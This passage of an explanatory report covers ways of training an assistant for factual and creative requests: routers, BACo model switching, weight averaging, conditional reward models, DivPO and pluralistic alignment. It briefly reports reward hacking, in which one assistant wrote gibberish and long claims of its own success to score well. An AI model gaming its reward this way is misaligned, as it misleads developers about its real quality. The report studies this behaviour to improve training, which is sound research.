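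Routing can send a request to a different model, with different weights. OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in 2025, mainly to decide which questions needed a slower reasoning model. The Decoder reports that the share of users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience.

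By August 2026 OpenAI had gone further towards a single model for some paying users. It announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model would provide both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider for how much thought it gave each answer. OpenAI wanted a consistent tone, so that moving the slider wouldn't feel like switching models. But the update also split Sol into two versions, a new one only for everyday chat and the existing one for OpenAI's work and coding products.

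Routing has since returned in ChatGPT Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. They choose a model for each task and can use several on one task, according to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026).

| Product | What changes | Weights or prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT personalities | Style and tone | Prompt, though training for a preset can alter the shared weights |
| Slider in GPT-5.6 Sol | Amount of reasoning | Neither |
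| GPT-5.6 Sol for chat and for work | Version tuned for the setting | Probably weights |
| ChatGPT Dots | Model used for the task | Weights |
| Mistral Small Creative | Fine-tuning for creative writing | Weights |

Only the last of these is a separate model for creative writing. Mistral, a French developer, fine-tuned it for fiction, role-play and chat. Mistral deprecated version 25.12 on 31 March 2026 and now directs new users to Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model. OpenAI's variants and routers divide work by difficulty or setting, so a factual question and a request for a metaphor can go to the same model.

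### Switching models from one word to the next

Model variants can also share a single request. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BACo, the method used to produce CreativeInstruct's training stories. BACo switches between a base model and its assistant version, aiming to combine the base model's variety with the assistant's quality. In a preliminary test of Llama 3 8B with ten answers per request, the base version gave an average of 8.13 distinct answers and the assistant gave 2.58. On a reward model's scale of quality, the base version scored 1.28 and the assistant scored 7.62.

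The best version decides which model to use as follows:

1. The assistant always writes the first token.
2. At each word boundary, if the assistant's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it.
3. Otherwise, if the base model gives its own favourite token a probability below a threshold, γ, the base model writes the next word.
4. In all other cases the assistant writes it.
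5. The answer can end only when ending is the assistant's most likely choice.

An invented example shows how this could produce a metaphor about time, with γ set to 0.3:

| Base model's highest probability | Assistant's favourite | Model used | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | Time | Assistant | Time |
| 0.75 | is | Assistant | is |
| 0.60 | a | Assistant | a |
| 0.12 | river | Base | lodger |
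| 0.20 | full stop | Assistant | . |

The assistant alone would probably have written "river". The base model takes over at that word because it spreads its probability over many continuations. Its probability is also spread out at the end, but the punctuation rule takes precedence. Raising γ makes the base model generate more of the words, so an operator can adjust variety without retraining either model.

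Wang and colleagues compared methods on instruction following, dialogue and creative writing, using eleven measures of diversity and two of quality. They varied each method's settings and calculated the area under the resulting trade-off curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. BACo scored 0.403. The next best method, which inserts some of an assistant's words into a base model's text, scored 0.261, and varying the assistant's temperature scored 0.186.

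Four expert annotators also judged BACo's answers more creative than the assistant's for 79.6% of prompts in NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, and for 61.8% of prompts from real conversations. They rated its answers higher for quality too, with 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench.

Choosing at random between the base model and the assistant scored 0.451 on NoveltyBench, almost as high as the 0.474 for the best routing rule. But random switching mostly varied the wording, and the rule did much better on measures of meaning. The score fell to 0.014 when a second assistant replaced the base model. A pair of models adds little variety if both have had similar assistant training, which is another reason to split off a creative variant early.

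The advantage was inconsistent when Sahu and colleagues tested BACo against their own method, CreativeInstruct. The table compares BACo with the ordinary assistant on stories. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different stories a set contains.

| Model | Difference in meaning, assistant / BACo | Vendi score, assistant / BACo | Difference in plot, assistant / BACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 / 0.255 | 2.91 / 3.50 | 0.366 / 0.374 |
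| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 / 0.348 | 2.68 / 3.20 | 0.442 / 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 / 0.259 | 2.36 / 2.57 | 0.416 / 0.370 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 / 0.265 | 3.26 / 2.97 | 0.453 / 0.395 |

BACo's stories were more varied than the assistant's on every measure for one model, less varied on every measure for another, and had mixed results for the other two. For three of the four models, they were also less relevant to the request. Sahu and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and a different γ might have given BACo better results. Even so, an operator should test BACo on the models and requests they plan to use.

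For factual questions, the threshold is reassuring when the base model gives the correct answer a high probability. If "Mexico" has a probability of 0.8, the assistant writes the word. But if the question is about the Rosenblatt Award and the base model's most likely name has a probability of 0.1, the base model writes the name, even though a well-trained assistant should abstain on that kind of question. Wang and colleagues found that BACo could add variety on school mathematics problems while keeping accuracy comparable, but they did not test factual recall or abstention.

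### Averaging two models into one

Another approach trains the variants separately and then averages their weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed this for models trained on different rewards. For a factual and a creative variant that started from the same model, the average is:

θ = λ · θ_factual + (1 − λ) · θ_creative

Each θ is a full set of weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer can choose after training. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either variant. Such averages are compromises between rewards, but the paper reports that they were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative did better on one reward without doing worse on another.

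The formula for the best policy helps to show when averaging should work. Suppose that averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the two models' log-probabilities, which is roughly plausible if neither has moved far from the starting model. If both variants used the same β, the combined policy is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp([λ · r_factual(x, y) + (1 − λ) · r_creative(x, y)] / β)

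This is the policy that would result from training one model on the average of the two rewards. In the earlier worked example, training at β = 0.1 raised the probability of the right answer to a factual question from 60% to 99.997%. If creative training doesn't change the probabilities of the answers to that question, averaging the two variants equally halves the effect of the factual reward, and the right answer still has a probability of about 99.6%.

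The average works badly where the rewards disagree. Suppose the factual reward scores a flat remark about clocks one point above the lodger metaphor, because the metaphor is literally false, and the creative reward scores the metaphor one point above the remark. At λ = 0.5 these differences cancel, and the averaged model chooses between the sentences as if neither variant had been trained. A developer could use a different λ for each kind of request, but would then need a way to tell which kind each request is, as with separate models.

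Developers still train specialist models separately, but they can combine them into a single product, as with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Combining the specialists' skills doesn't require averaging their weights.

### What separate models cost

Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to run two models together. On one graphics processor, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 for the assistant alone, and used 29.2 gibibytes of memory instead of 15.1. They had not optimised it for speed. A router that sends each whole request to one variant avoids most of the delay, but the operator still has to keep both variants available. If the router switches models mid-conversation, the new model normally has to process all the earlier messages before it can reply.

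BACo also needs the base model, which some developers don't release. Sahu and colleagues could not run it on Qwen3 32B for that reason.

Routing errors can cancel the benefit of specialisation. Suppose a single model gets 8% of factual questions wrong, a factual variant 5% and a creative variant 20%. If the router sends a share e of factual questions to the creative variant, the overall error rate is 5% + 15% × e, so the pair is more accurate than the single model only if e is below 20%. If one factual question in six goes to the creative variant, the error rate is 7.5%, which removes most of the advantage. The best classifiers that Jain and colleagues tested were wrong about one time in six across eight categories, though many of those mistakes would not have sent a factual question to a creative model.

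Users may also distrust a choice they can't see. ChatGPT's router did not always pick the most capable model, and some users suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money, according to The Decoder.

Every variant needs its own safety tests. Microsoft updated its partly automated tests for Copilot in Bing each time the product changed. The tests measured harmful content and unsupported claims as well as performance. Three separately trained styles would each need testing, and the Beyoncé request shows that their restrictions could differ in ways users would not expect. BACo has a further problem because one of its two models is a base model, which has had no safety training. Wang and colleagues advise using content filters with BACo and keeping it out of safety-critical work.

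The router can become part of the safety system. OpenAI's router sent users who showed signs of distress to models better suited to help them, and free users lost that protection when the company removed the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better on safety tests.

Requests that need both kinds of answer are harder to divide. For a story about the Lisbon earthquake with a factual afterword, the creative variant could write the story and the factual one the afterword. The factual variant could also check the date in the story, but it would have to distinguish the date, which should be true, from the baker, who is invented. A slogan for headphones is too short to split, so the factual variant could only check the battery life after the creative one writes it. If it changed "thirty hours" to "twenty", the slogan might lose its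 rhythm, and the creative variant would have to rewrite it.

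## Reward models that depend on the kind of request

A developer can avoid passing a slogan between two models by keeping one network and changing how training scores its answers. An ordinary reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y). A conditional reward model has one more input:

r(x, y, c)

Here c specifies the standard to apply, such as "accurate" or "inventive", as a label, a sentence or a list of criteria. The developer needs the reward model only during training, so the finished assistant costs no more to run than any other single model.

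The table gives invented scores for three replies to "Tell me the story of how coffee was discovered". The last column is the average for a training set in which 60% of the examples of this request call for accuracy and 40% for invention.

| Reply | Score under "accurate" | Score under "inventive" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Labelled legend | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Invented bedtime tale | −2 | 2 | −0.4 |

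The bedtime tale is the worst reply under one standard and the best under the other, though its words are the same.

What the assistant learns from these scores depends on whether it can see c too. If the system prompt states the standard, the policy has a separate distribution for each one. It can give the history to students and the tale to parents, and earn 2 points each time. If only the reward model sees c, the policy can do no better than follow the average:

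π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_c p(c | x) · r(x, y, c) / β)

Here p(c | x) is the share of this prompt's training examples that use standard c. With β at 0.05 and three replies that start out equally likely, the policy gives the labelled legend 98% of the time and earns about 1 point. This is a reasonable compromise, which the Borda count in the earlier coffee example did not produce. But the average gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of inventiveness, and the comparisons don't guarantee that the two are worth the same.

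### Why the prompt may not be enough

An ordinary reward model also reads the prompt, so it could infer which standard applies without a label. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw this happen when most prompts made their purpose clear, but many prompts don't. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt as a partial statement of what the user intends. The better reply to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. The paper cites earlier work in which raters agreed on only about 65% of comparisons.

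They show that a reward model's error has two possible sources. Take two answers to one prompt, and let Δ_c be the true difference between their scores under the right standard, c. The model guesses that the standard is ĉ, and Δ̂ is its own estimate of the difference. Then:

error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term is the error the model would make even if it were given the right standard. The second is the error from guessing the wrong standard, which matters most when two good answers compete. Suppose a model scores the coffee replies perfectly under either standard but mistakes a student for a parent. The history should beat the tale by 4 points, but the model scores it 3 points below the tale, an error of 7. If the tale were replaced by a garbled reply that scores −5 under both standards, the model would still pick the history despite the same wrong guess.

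### InternLM2's system prompts for the reward model

An early large-scale version appeared in InternLM2, an open-weight Chinese model. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe using one reward model to reconcile preferences that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They put a different system prompt in front of each kind of data, whereas Meta's Llama 2 had used separate reward models. They started from a model that could already follow system prompts and trained it on up to 2.4 million comparisons, covering dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code and mathematics.

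They also changed the loss so that easy pairs counted for less. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the loss for a pair is:

−[1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½)]² · log P

A pair that the model gets wrong keeps its full loss, while the loss for a pair that it gets right with 90% confidence is multiplied by 0.04. A second term keeps scores between −5 and 5, so that different versions of the reward model score on a similar scale.

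During reinforcement learning, the assistant answered about 200,000 prompts. The training program added the system prompt for the relevant domain to each answer just before the reward model scored it. The assistant never saw that system prompt, so it had to learn from the request alone which kind of answer would score well.

To test the idea, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter reward model twice on the same mix of data, once with the system prompts and once without. The table shows how often each version's choice matched the recorded preference.

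| Test data | Without system prompts | With system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first set | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Helpfulness, second set | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Replies on Reddit | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% |

The gains are largest for summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics. A reward model can easily recognise a mathematics problem, so the label seems to help even when the kind of request is obvious. This may be because the label identifies the group of raters the model is imitating as well as the task. UltraRM, a general reward model that Cai and colleagues included for comparison, agreed with the harmlessness data only 37% of the time. That is worse than chance, probably because UltraRM was applying the standard for helpfulness.

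Reinforcement learning improved the 20-billion-parameter assistant at both factual and creative work. Its score on AlignBench, a Chinese test that a judge model marks out of 10, rose from 6.41 to 8.02 for knowledge and from 6.69 to 7.93 for writing. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 48.7 to 42.2. Cai and colleagues did not train a comparison assistant against the reward model without system prompts, so the system prompts may have contributed little to these changes. They also didn't measure abstention or whether the assistant's poems varied when the same request was repeated.

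### Whether reward models obey the stated standard

A condition is useful only if the reward model's scores depend on it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the stated context. One example has two essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first should win if the context calls for verified nutritional facts and history, and the second if it calls for the economic effect on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time in a small check.

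Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as the design requires. With a one-sentence criterion, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 86.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 90.1%. After training on such examples, the small model reached 98.5%. The researchers deliberately made the choice easy once the context was known, so these scores mainly measure how well a model attends to the context. On a dataset the small model had not trained on, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%.

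The models did much worse when the context contradicted their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues instructed them to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would rarely agree with the original preferences. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with them 86.5% of the time, while the specially trained model agreed 29.3% of the time. On real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, even the specially trained model agreed 51.8% of the time. A developer who tells a reward model to prefer "inventive" answers should therefore check that it isn't still rewarding polished ones instead.

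Results on Chatbot Arena also show that a user's standard is hard to guess. The trained model predicted 77.2% of users' choices with no context. Adding a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and both replies raised accuracy only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the user had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but that figure is too high because a context written after seeing the choice can reveal it. Still, the small gain from guessing without seeing the choice suggests that applying a known standard is easier than finding out which one a user had in mind.

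### Writing the criteria for each request

Two labels cannot cover everything that users want, so the condition can instead be a list of criteria written for each prompt. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a language model write the list and then score an answer on each item. The overall score is a weighted sum:

S = Σ βⱼ · sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is the weight of that criterion (not the β of the KL penalty). The paper's example is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to associate bullet points with thoroughness may favour a shallow outline. Criteria such as depth and logical flow make the score reflect what the student needs.

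With GPT-4o as the judge, generated criteria raised agreement with the preferred answers from 88.5% to 93.3% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The gains on two general tests were between one and two percentage points. With GPT-4 as the judge, accuracy on one set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 79.9% to 78.0%. Gupta and colleagues also used the method to relabel training data for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the new labels won 18.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for length, compared with 16.6% when trained on the original labels.

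Gupta and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that no weighted sum of those criteria can predict at all. The theorem doesn't show that such a standard is likely to matter. Each generated list is also finite, so a model can still leave out what a particular user cares about. They acknowledge that the criteria can change from one run to the next and that writing them is expensive. Writing one list and applying it to every answer was more accurate than writing a new list for each answer, which could judge a river metaphor and a lodger metaphor by different standards.

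### Rewards built for writing

In 2025, researchers put generated criteria to work in reinforcement learning for writing. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a judge that reads two answers side by side. It writes principles suited to the request, criticises both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The assistant then learns as follows:

1. It writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example sixteen.
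2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference earns 1, and one that doesn't earns −1.
4. If nearly all the answers win or nearly all lose, the algorithm skips the prompt, because the comparison says little about which answers are better.

The reference comes from the assistant's latest answers, so the standard rises as the assistant improves.

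Jia and colleagues used the pairwise judge to train the base model Qwen3-32B, without first training it on example answers. Its score rose from 6.89 to 8.29 on WritingBench, a broad writing test, and from 1.23 to 3.84 on the team's own test set, which was scored with a separate reward model. An assistant trained with an ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time, got 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than DeepSeek-R1, but only 2.83 on the team's test. Jia and colleagues saw its answers turn into largely unreadable gibberish. It also learned to add long explanations of how well it had met the request, with an average length of 417, compared with 58 for the assistant trained with the pairwise judge.

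On creative writing, the ordinary reward model had agreed with human preferences 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. A reward model can therefore do well on a fixed set of comparisons and still be easy to exploit once an assistant trains against it. When training started from an already fine-tuned assistant, people found the pairwise method better than the ordinary reward on 28 requests, worse on 18 and equal on 120, a margin that chance could easily produce. The pairwise method's advantage over the fine-tuned assistant was much clearer, with better results on 47 requests and worse on 13.

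Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combine a score for writing quality with a pass-or-fail check of requirements such as length and format. The checker, another language model, turns each request into a checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. An answer that fails loses enough points to fall below the group's average, so training makes it less likely however well written it is. The penalty, δ, must be at least:

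δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − Σ r) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of answers, k is how many fail, r_max is the highest score among the failing answers, Σ r is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the average the failures should fall.

The rule suits the slogan for headphones with a twenty-hour battery. Suppose three slogans score 8, 7 and 4 for quality, but the best one gives the battery life as thirty hours. With γ at 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The false slogan drops from 8 to 4, the new average is 5, and only the accurate slogan that scored 7 is above average. A fixed average of the two signals doesn't guarantee that a false slogan ends up below average, because when most of a group fails, the best-written failure can still come out above it.

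The table shows what each kind of reward did to Qwen2.5-32B. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Pass-or-fail check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

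Rewarding either quality or compliance alone damaged the other. The quality-only model also wrote longer and longer answers, averaging more than 1,400 tokens. RLMR improved on the original model in all three tests, though rewarding compliance alone worked best on ComplexBench. In human comparisons, RLMR won 45.5% of the time against the quality-only model and 33.5% against the fixed-average model; the rest were ties or losses.

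This is good evidence that one training run can teach both a strict requirement and a matter of taste if meeting the requirement is a condition for reward. But a word limit is much easier to check than a fact. Checking the slogan would require the product's specifications, and checking the Lisbon story would require knowing which details should be true.

### Why one score per answer cannot ask for variety

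None of these rewards encourages a model to give different users different metaphors. If the river and lodger metaphors get the same score, a model that always writes about rivers scores as well as one that alternates. Adding a condition doesn't help, because r(x, y, "inventive") still scores one answer at a time. A developer could lower the score for rivers, but then every user might get the lodger. Jia and colleagues' judge does compare two answers, but it rewards the better one rather than the difference between them.

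A score that rewards variety also has to depend on the other answers. If the policy gives the river with probability p and the lodger otherwise, the probability that two users get different metaphors is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always picks the river, about 5% when it picks the river forty times as often as the lodger, and highest, at 50%, when it picks both equally often. A reward based on this probability would favour an even split. MODA's distance between roles and Sinha and colleagues' correction for repeated answers both make the score depend on the other answers in the group.

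### Choosing pairs for variety

DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, takes the other answers into account by changing only which pairs the model learns from in DPO. Ordinary DPO often trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. DivPO trains it to prefer the most unusual of the good answers over the most typical of the bad ones.

Suppose a model writes these six metaphors about time. The simplest way to measure how unusual each one is would be to use its probability under the model.

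| Metaphor | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A river that never turns back | 0.90 | 30% |
| A river carrying us to the sea | 0.85 | 20% |
| A lodger who leaves with the furniture | 0.80 | 2% |
| A tailor who never measures twice | 0.65 | 1% |
| A river that is like time | 0.30 | 15% |
| A seven of wet purple | 0.20 | 0.1% |

The rewards cover a range of 0.70, and a setting, ρ, determines how much of that range counts as good or bad at each end. At ρ = 20%, that is 0.14, so an answer is good if it scores at least 0.76 and bad if it scores at most 0.34. The first three metaphors are good and the last two are bad. The model learns to prefer the lodger, the rarest of the good ones, to the circular river, the more common of the bad ones. Ordinary DPO would have taught it to prefer the first river to the wet purple seven, which it already hardly ever writes.

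Raising ρ to 40% lowers the threshold for a good answer to 0.62. The tailor answer now qualifies and replaces the lodger answer as the winner because it is rarer, even though its reward is lower. At ρ = 0, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B to generate random people, each with a name, a birthplace and a job. They sampled 10,000 replies and measured the share of valid replies with a unique value, averaged over the three attributes. The original model's share was 24.1%. Training with ordinary DPO on newly generated answers reduced it to 8.5%, while DivPO raised it to 54.1%. Both trained models almost always used the right format, and a general reward model gave their replies similar scores.

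Next, they trained the model to suggest five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's word lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower for quality. They then gave the lists to the original Llama to turn into full stories, and varied ρ:

| Source of the word lists | Different words across 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
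| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

DivPO lets a developer trade quality for variety, and moderate settings reduce quality only slightly. But all the measures of variety count words, and Karouzos and colleagues found that stories can vary more in wording while their ideas grow more alike. Lanchantin and colleagues also didn't test how the training affected factual answers, where the method would be risky. If a reward model gave high scores to three plausible winners of the Rosenblatt Award, DivPO would teach the language model to prefer the name it considered least likely.

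### Giving unusual answers more weight

Another approach keeps the usual pairs but gives some of them more weight. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the preferred answer's deviation, which is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. If the lodger answer has a deviation of 0.6 and the river answer 0.2, a pair in which the lodger answer is preferred counts three times as much as one in which the river answer is.

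They trained on stories from the same Reddit forum that LitBench drew on, where many people answer one prompt. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as diverse as a human-written set and about as good as those by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but a small change to the loss or better training stories fixed this. The method needs at least three answers to each prompt, because with only two, each is equally far from the other. The weights also depend on the training stories, not on what the model currently writes, so they wouldn't change if the model began to overuse the lodger.

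Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

Each λ sets the weight of the corresponding quality. When only λ_d is nonzero, the method is the same as Chung and colleagues'. The training data came from psychological tests of creativity, in which at least two people had rated each response. The researchers used about 42,000 English pairs from a collection of more than 200,000 responses.

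Models trained for novelty, diversity or surprise did best on the trait they were trained for. Adding a reward for general quality raised quality but lowered that trait. When people compared short texts for creativity, the model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o, and the version with the quality reward added did slightly worse than the one without it. That test used only four prompts and 320 comparisons, spread across many pairs of models. On NoveltyBench, the new models were more novel than the other models tested, but a model trained only on example answers scored higher for quality.

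Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt hadn't asked for them. None of the four weights measured this. The training data included tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for harmful ideas. The researchers describe the increase as an observation and give no rate, so its size is unknown. They advise against using the models for safety-critical work.

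### Rewarding variety only where the task wants it

These methods treat every training prompt as a creative one. An assistant for general use needs the reward for difference to depend on the request too. A simple form is:

reward = r(x, y, c) + λ(c) · d_c(y, Y)

Here Y is the set of other answers to the prompt, and d_c measures the kind of difference that matters under standard c. For "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", λ is zero, so only accuracy counts. For a request for a metaphor, λ is positive and d_c measures the difference in imagery. For a question about how many divisors 196 has, d_c could compare methods while r checks that the answer is nine.

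Jain and colleagues' eight categories specify both the kind of request and what counts as a different answer to it, and the team used them this way in preliminary experiments with rewards. This approach is more precise than a general bonus for variety, which would reward a model for answering "Argentina" after answering "Mexico" fifteen times. It would still need a minimum for r, like MODA's gate, to exclude nonsense.

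### How conditional rewards fail

The most obvious failure is to apply the wrong standard. If a developer labels some factual prompts as creative, training will reward invention on them. Suppose a request is plainly for history, but a share e of its training examples are labelled "inventive". Using the scores in the coffee table, the history averages 2 − 3e and the labelled legend always scores 1, so the history stays ahead as long as e is below one-third. Jain and colleagues' best classifiers are wrong about one time in six, so if their errors were random, the policy would still learn to give the history.

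Each routing error sends a real user to the wrong model, whereas errors in training labels can average out over many similar requests, and the developer can check the labels before training starts. Systematic errors don't average out, though. A classifier that labelled every request containing "story" as creative would mislabel every request for the story behind the Lisbon earthquake, and the assistant would learn to embellish its answers to such questions.

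An assistant can also exploit a correctly chosen standard, as with the gibberish that scored well on WritingBench and the ever longer answers in Liao and colleagues' quality-only run. More standards give an assistant more weaknesses to exploit, and a developer has to watch for them under each condition separately. Cai and colleagues looked for such tricks after each of three rounds of training and found that adding between 20 and 100 comparisons that exposed a trick was enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding it. This repair needs little data, but someone has to notice the problem first, and a person may take longer to notice bad taste in metaphors than gibberish.

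The hardest failures involve conditions that nobody wrote down. A developer who records only "accurate" and "inventive" has no label for a request for a slogan that must be both original and true, or for a parent's request for an invented story that won't frighten a child. The toxic answers from the creativity-trained models may be an example, since the weights covered four qualities that did not include harmlessness.

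Some missing conditions can be inferred from people's choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences as five imaginary users would, then tried to infer each user's profile from some of those labels. With no profile, their reward model predicted 52.8% of the choices. This rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices and 76.2% with one inferred from 32, close to the 80.3% it reached with the true profile. Real people are less consistent than these imaginary users, and the same person may want facts at one time and fiction at another.

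## What the comparison means for choosing an alignment target

Under every remedy, someone has to decide which standard applies to a request, but who decides depends on the remedy. The table compares the remedies on this and on four practical points.

| | System prompts | Separate models | Conditional reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | None, unless the developer adds mode tokens or roles | One variant for each use, and sometimes a router | One reward model that reads the standard, and one assistant |
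| Ambiguous request | The operator's setting applies, whatever the user meant | The router or the user picks a variant, and a wrong pick affects the whole answer | The assistant leans towards what scored best on average in training, unless the prompt states the standard |
| Cost of running | A slightly longer prompt, or about double the computation for methods that score each token twice | Every variant has to stay available | The same as for any single model |
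| Ease of auditing | Anyone who can see the prompt can read it, but only tests show whether the model follows it | Each variant needs its own tests, and so does any router | The developer can check the labels and criteria, but outsiders can't unless the developer publishes them |
| Who decides the standard | The operator, within the developer's limits | The user, if there is a selector, and otherwise the developer | The developer and whoever labels the training data |

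Operators can audit system prompts more easily than users can. OpenAI notes in its December 2025 Model Spec that users typically see only some of the messages in a conversation, and that developers may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain.

A developer can also combine the remedies by training with a conditional reward model, showing the assistant the same statement of the standard that the reward model reads, and letting operators put that statement in the system prompt. Operators can then use the prompt to choose between ways of answering that the developer trained on purpose, instead of relying on whatever variety survived training. Cai and colleagues hid the reward model's prompt from the assistant, so their training did not give operators this control.

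Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest how to test a switch like this. Choose a set of measures, such as accuracy and originality, and write M_f for the model when its setting favours measure f. The model counts as steerable if, for every f and f′ in the set:

f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

The factual setting should be at least as accurate as the creative one, and the creative setting at least as original as the factual one. A model that ignored the setting would pass, because its scores would be the same in both, so an auditor should look for a clear gap. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest adding up f(M_f), the model's score on each measure in the matching setting, over all the measures. Suppose an assistant with no switch scores 70 for accuracy and 50 for originality, a total of 120. One with a switch might score 72 for accuracy in its factual setting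 and 65 for originality in its creative setting, a total of 137. The sum treats a point of accuracy as worth the same as a point of originality, an assumption the researchers concede many philosophers would reject.

### Three kinds of target

Even if an assistant switches well between factual and creative uses, its developer still has to choose an alignment target, the standard that the system is trained to meet. The target can be a single overall preference, which ranks answers by how much people like them. It can also be a context rule, which assigns a standard to each kind of situation, or a range of behaviours from which the user chooses.

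Suppose a nurse who trains junior colleagues asks for a realistic case of a patient who took too much methotrexate. Patients who take this drug for rheumatoid arthritis usually do so once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. The assistant should invent the patient, her job and the reason for the mix-up. But the weekly schedule, the warning signs (such as mouth ulcers) and the treatment have to be right, because the trainees may act on them.

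If the target is a single overall preference, the result depends on what the raters notice. Unless they are clinicians, they could prefer a moving story with the wrong treatment to a duller one with the right treatment. The nurse may also want twenty cases, and training on preferences between single answers doesn't reward the assistant for making the twenty patients different.

A context rule whose only categories are "factual" and "creative" works badly for made-up patient cases. The assistant might refuse to invent a patient under the factual standard, or invent the treatment under the creative one. The rule has to apply to individual claims within the answer, so that the assistant can invent the person but keeps the medicine true and doesn't present the case as real. Some personal details also affect the medicine. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* points out that leaving out a patient's age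 or race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. The assistant can therefore vary the patients' jobs freely but has to choose ages that fit the illness.

A range of behaviours lets the nurse ask for something the rule's author may not have foreseen, such as a case with one deliberate dosing error for trainees to find. A rule that every clinical statement must be true would forbid this useful exercise. But a novelist who chooses an "inventive" setting may not realise that it also makes the facts about the drug less reliable. If a user wants to submit the invented case to a medical journal as a real one, no setting should permit it, because readers would take it as a sincere claim.

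The range of behaviours therefore needs context rules that set defaults for users who choose nothing and limits for those who choose badly. For this request, the best target seems to be a rule that keeps the medical content accurate by default but lets the user openly change that for a legitimate purpose.

### What pluralism asks of an assistant

Sorensen and colleagues object to fitting a model to the average preference, because this treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three kinds of pluralism as alternatives. They write mainly about values and perspectives, but their definitions also apply to facts and metaphors.

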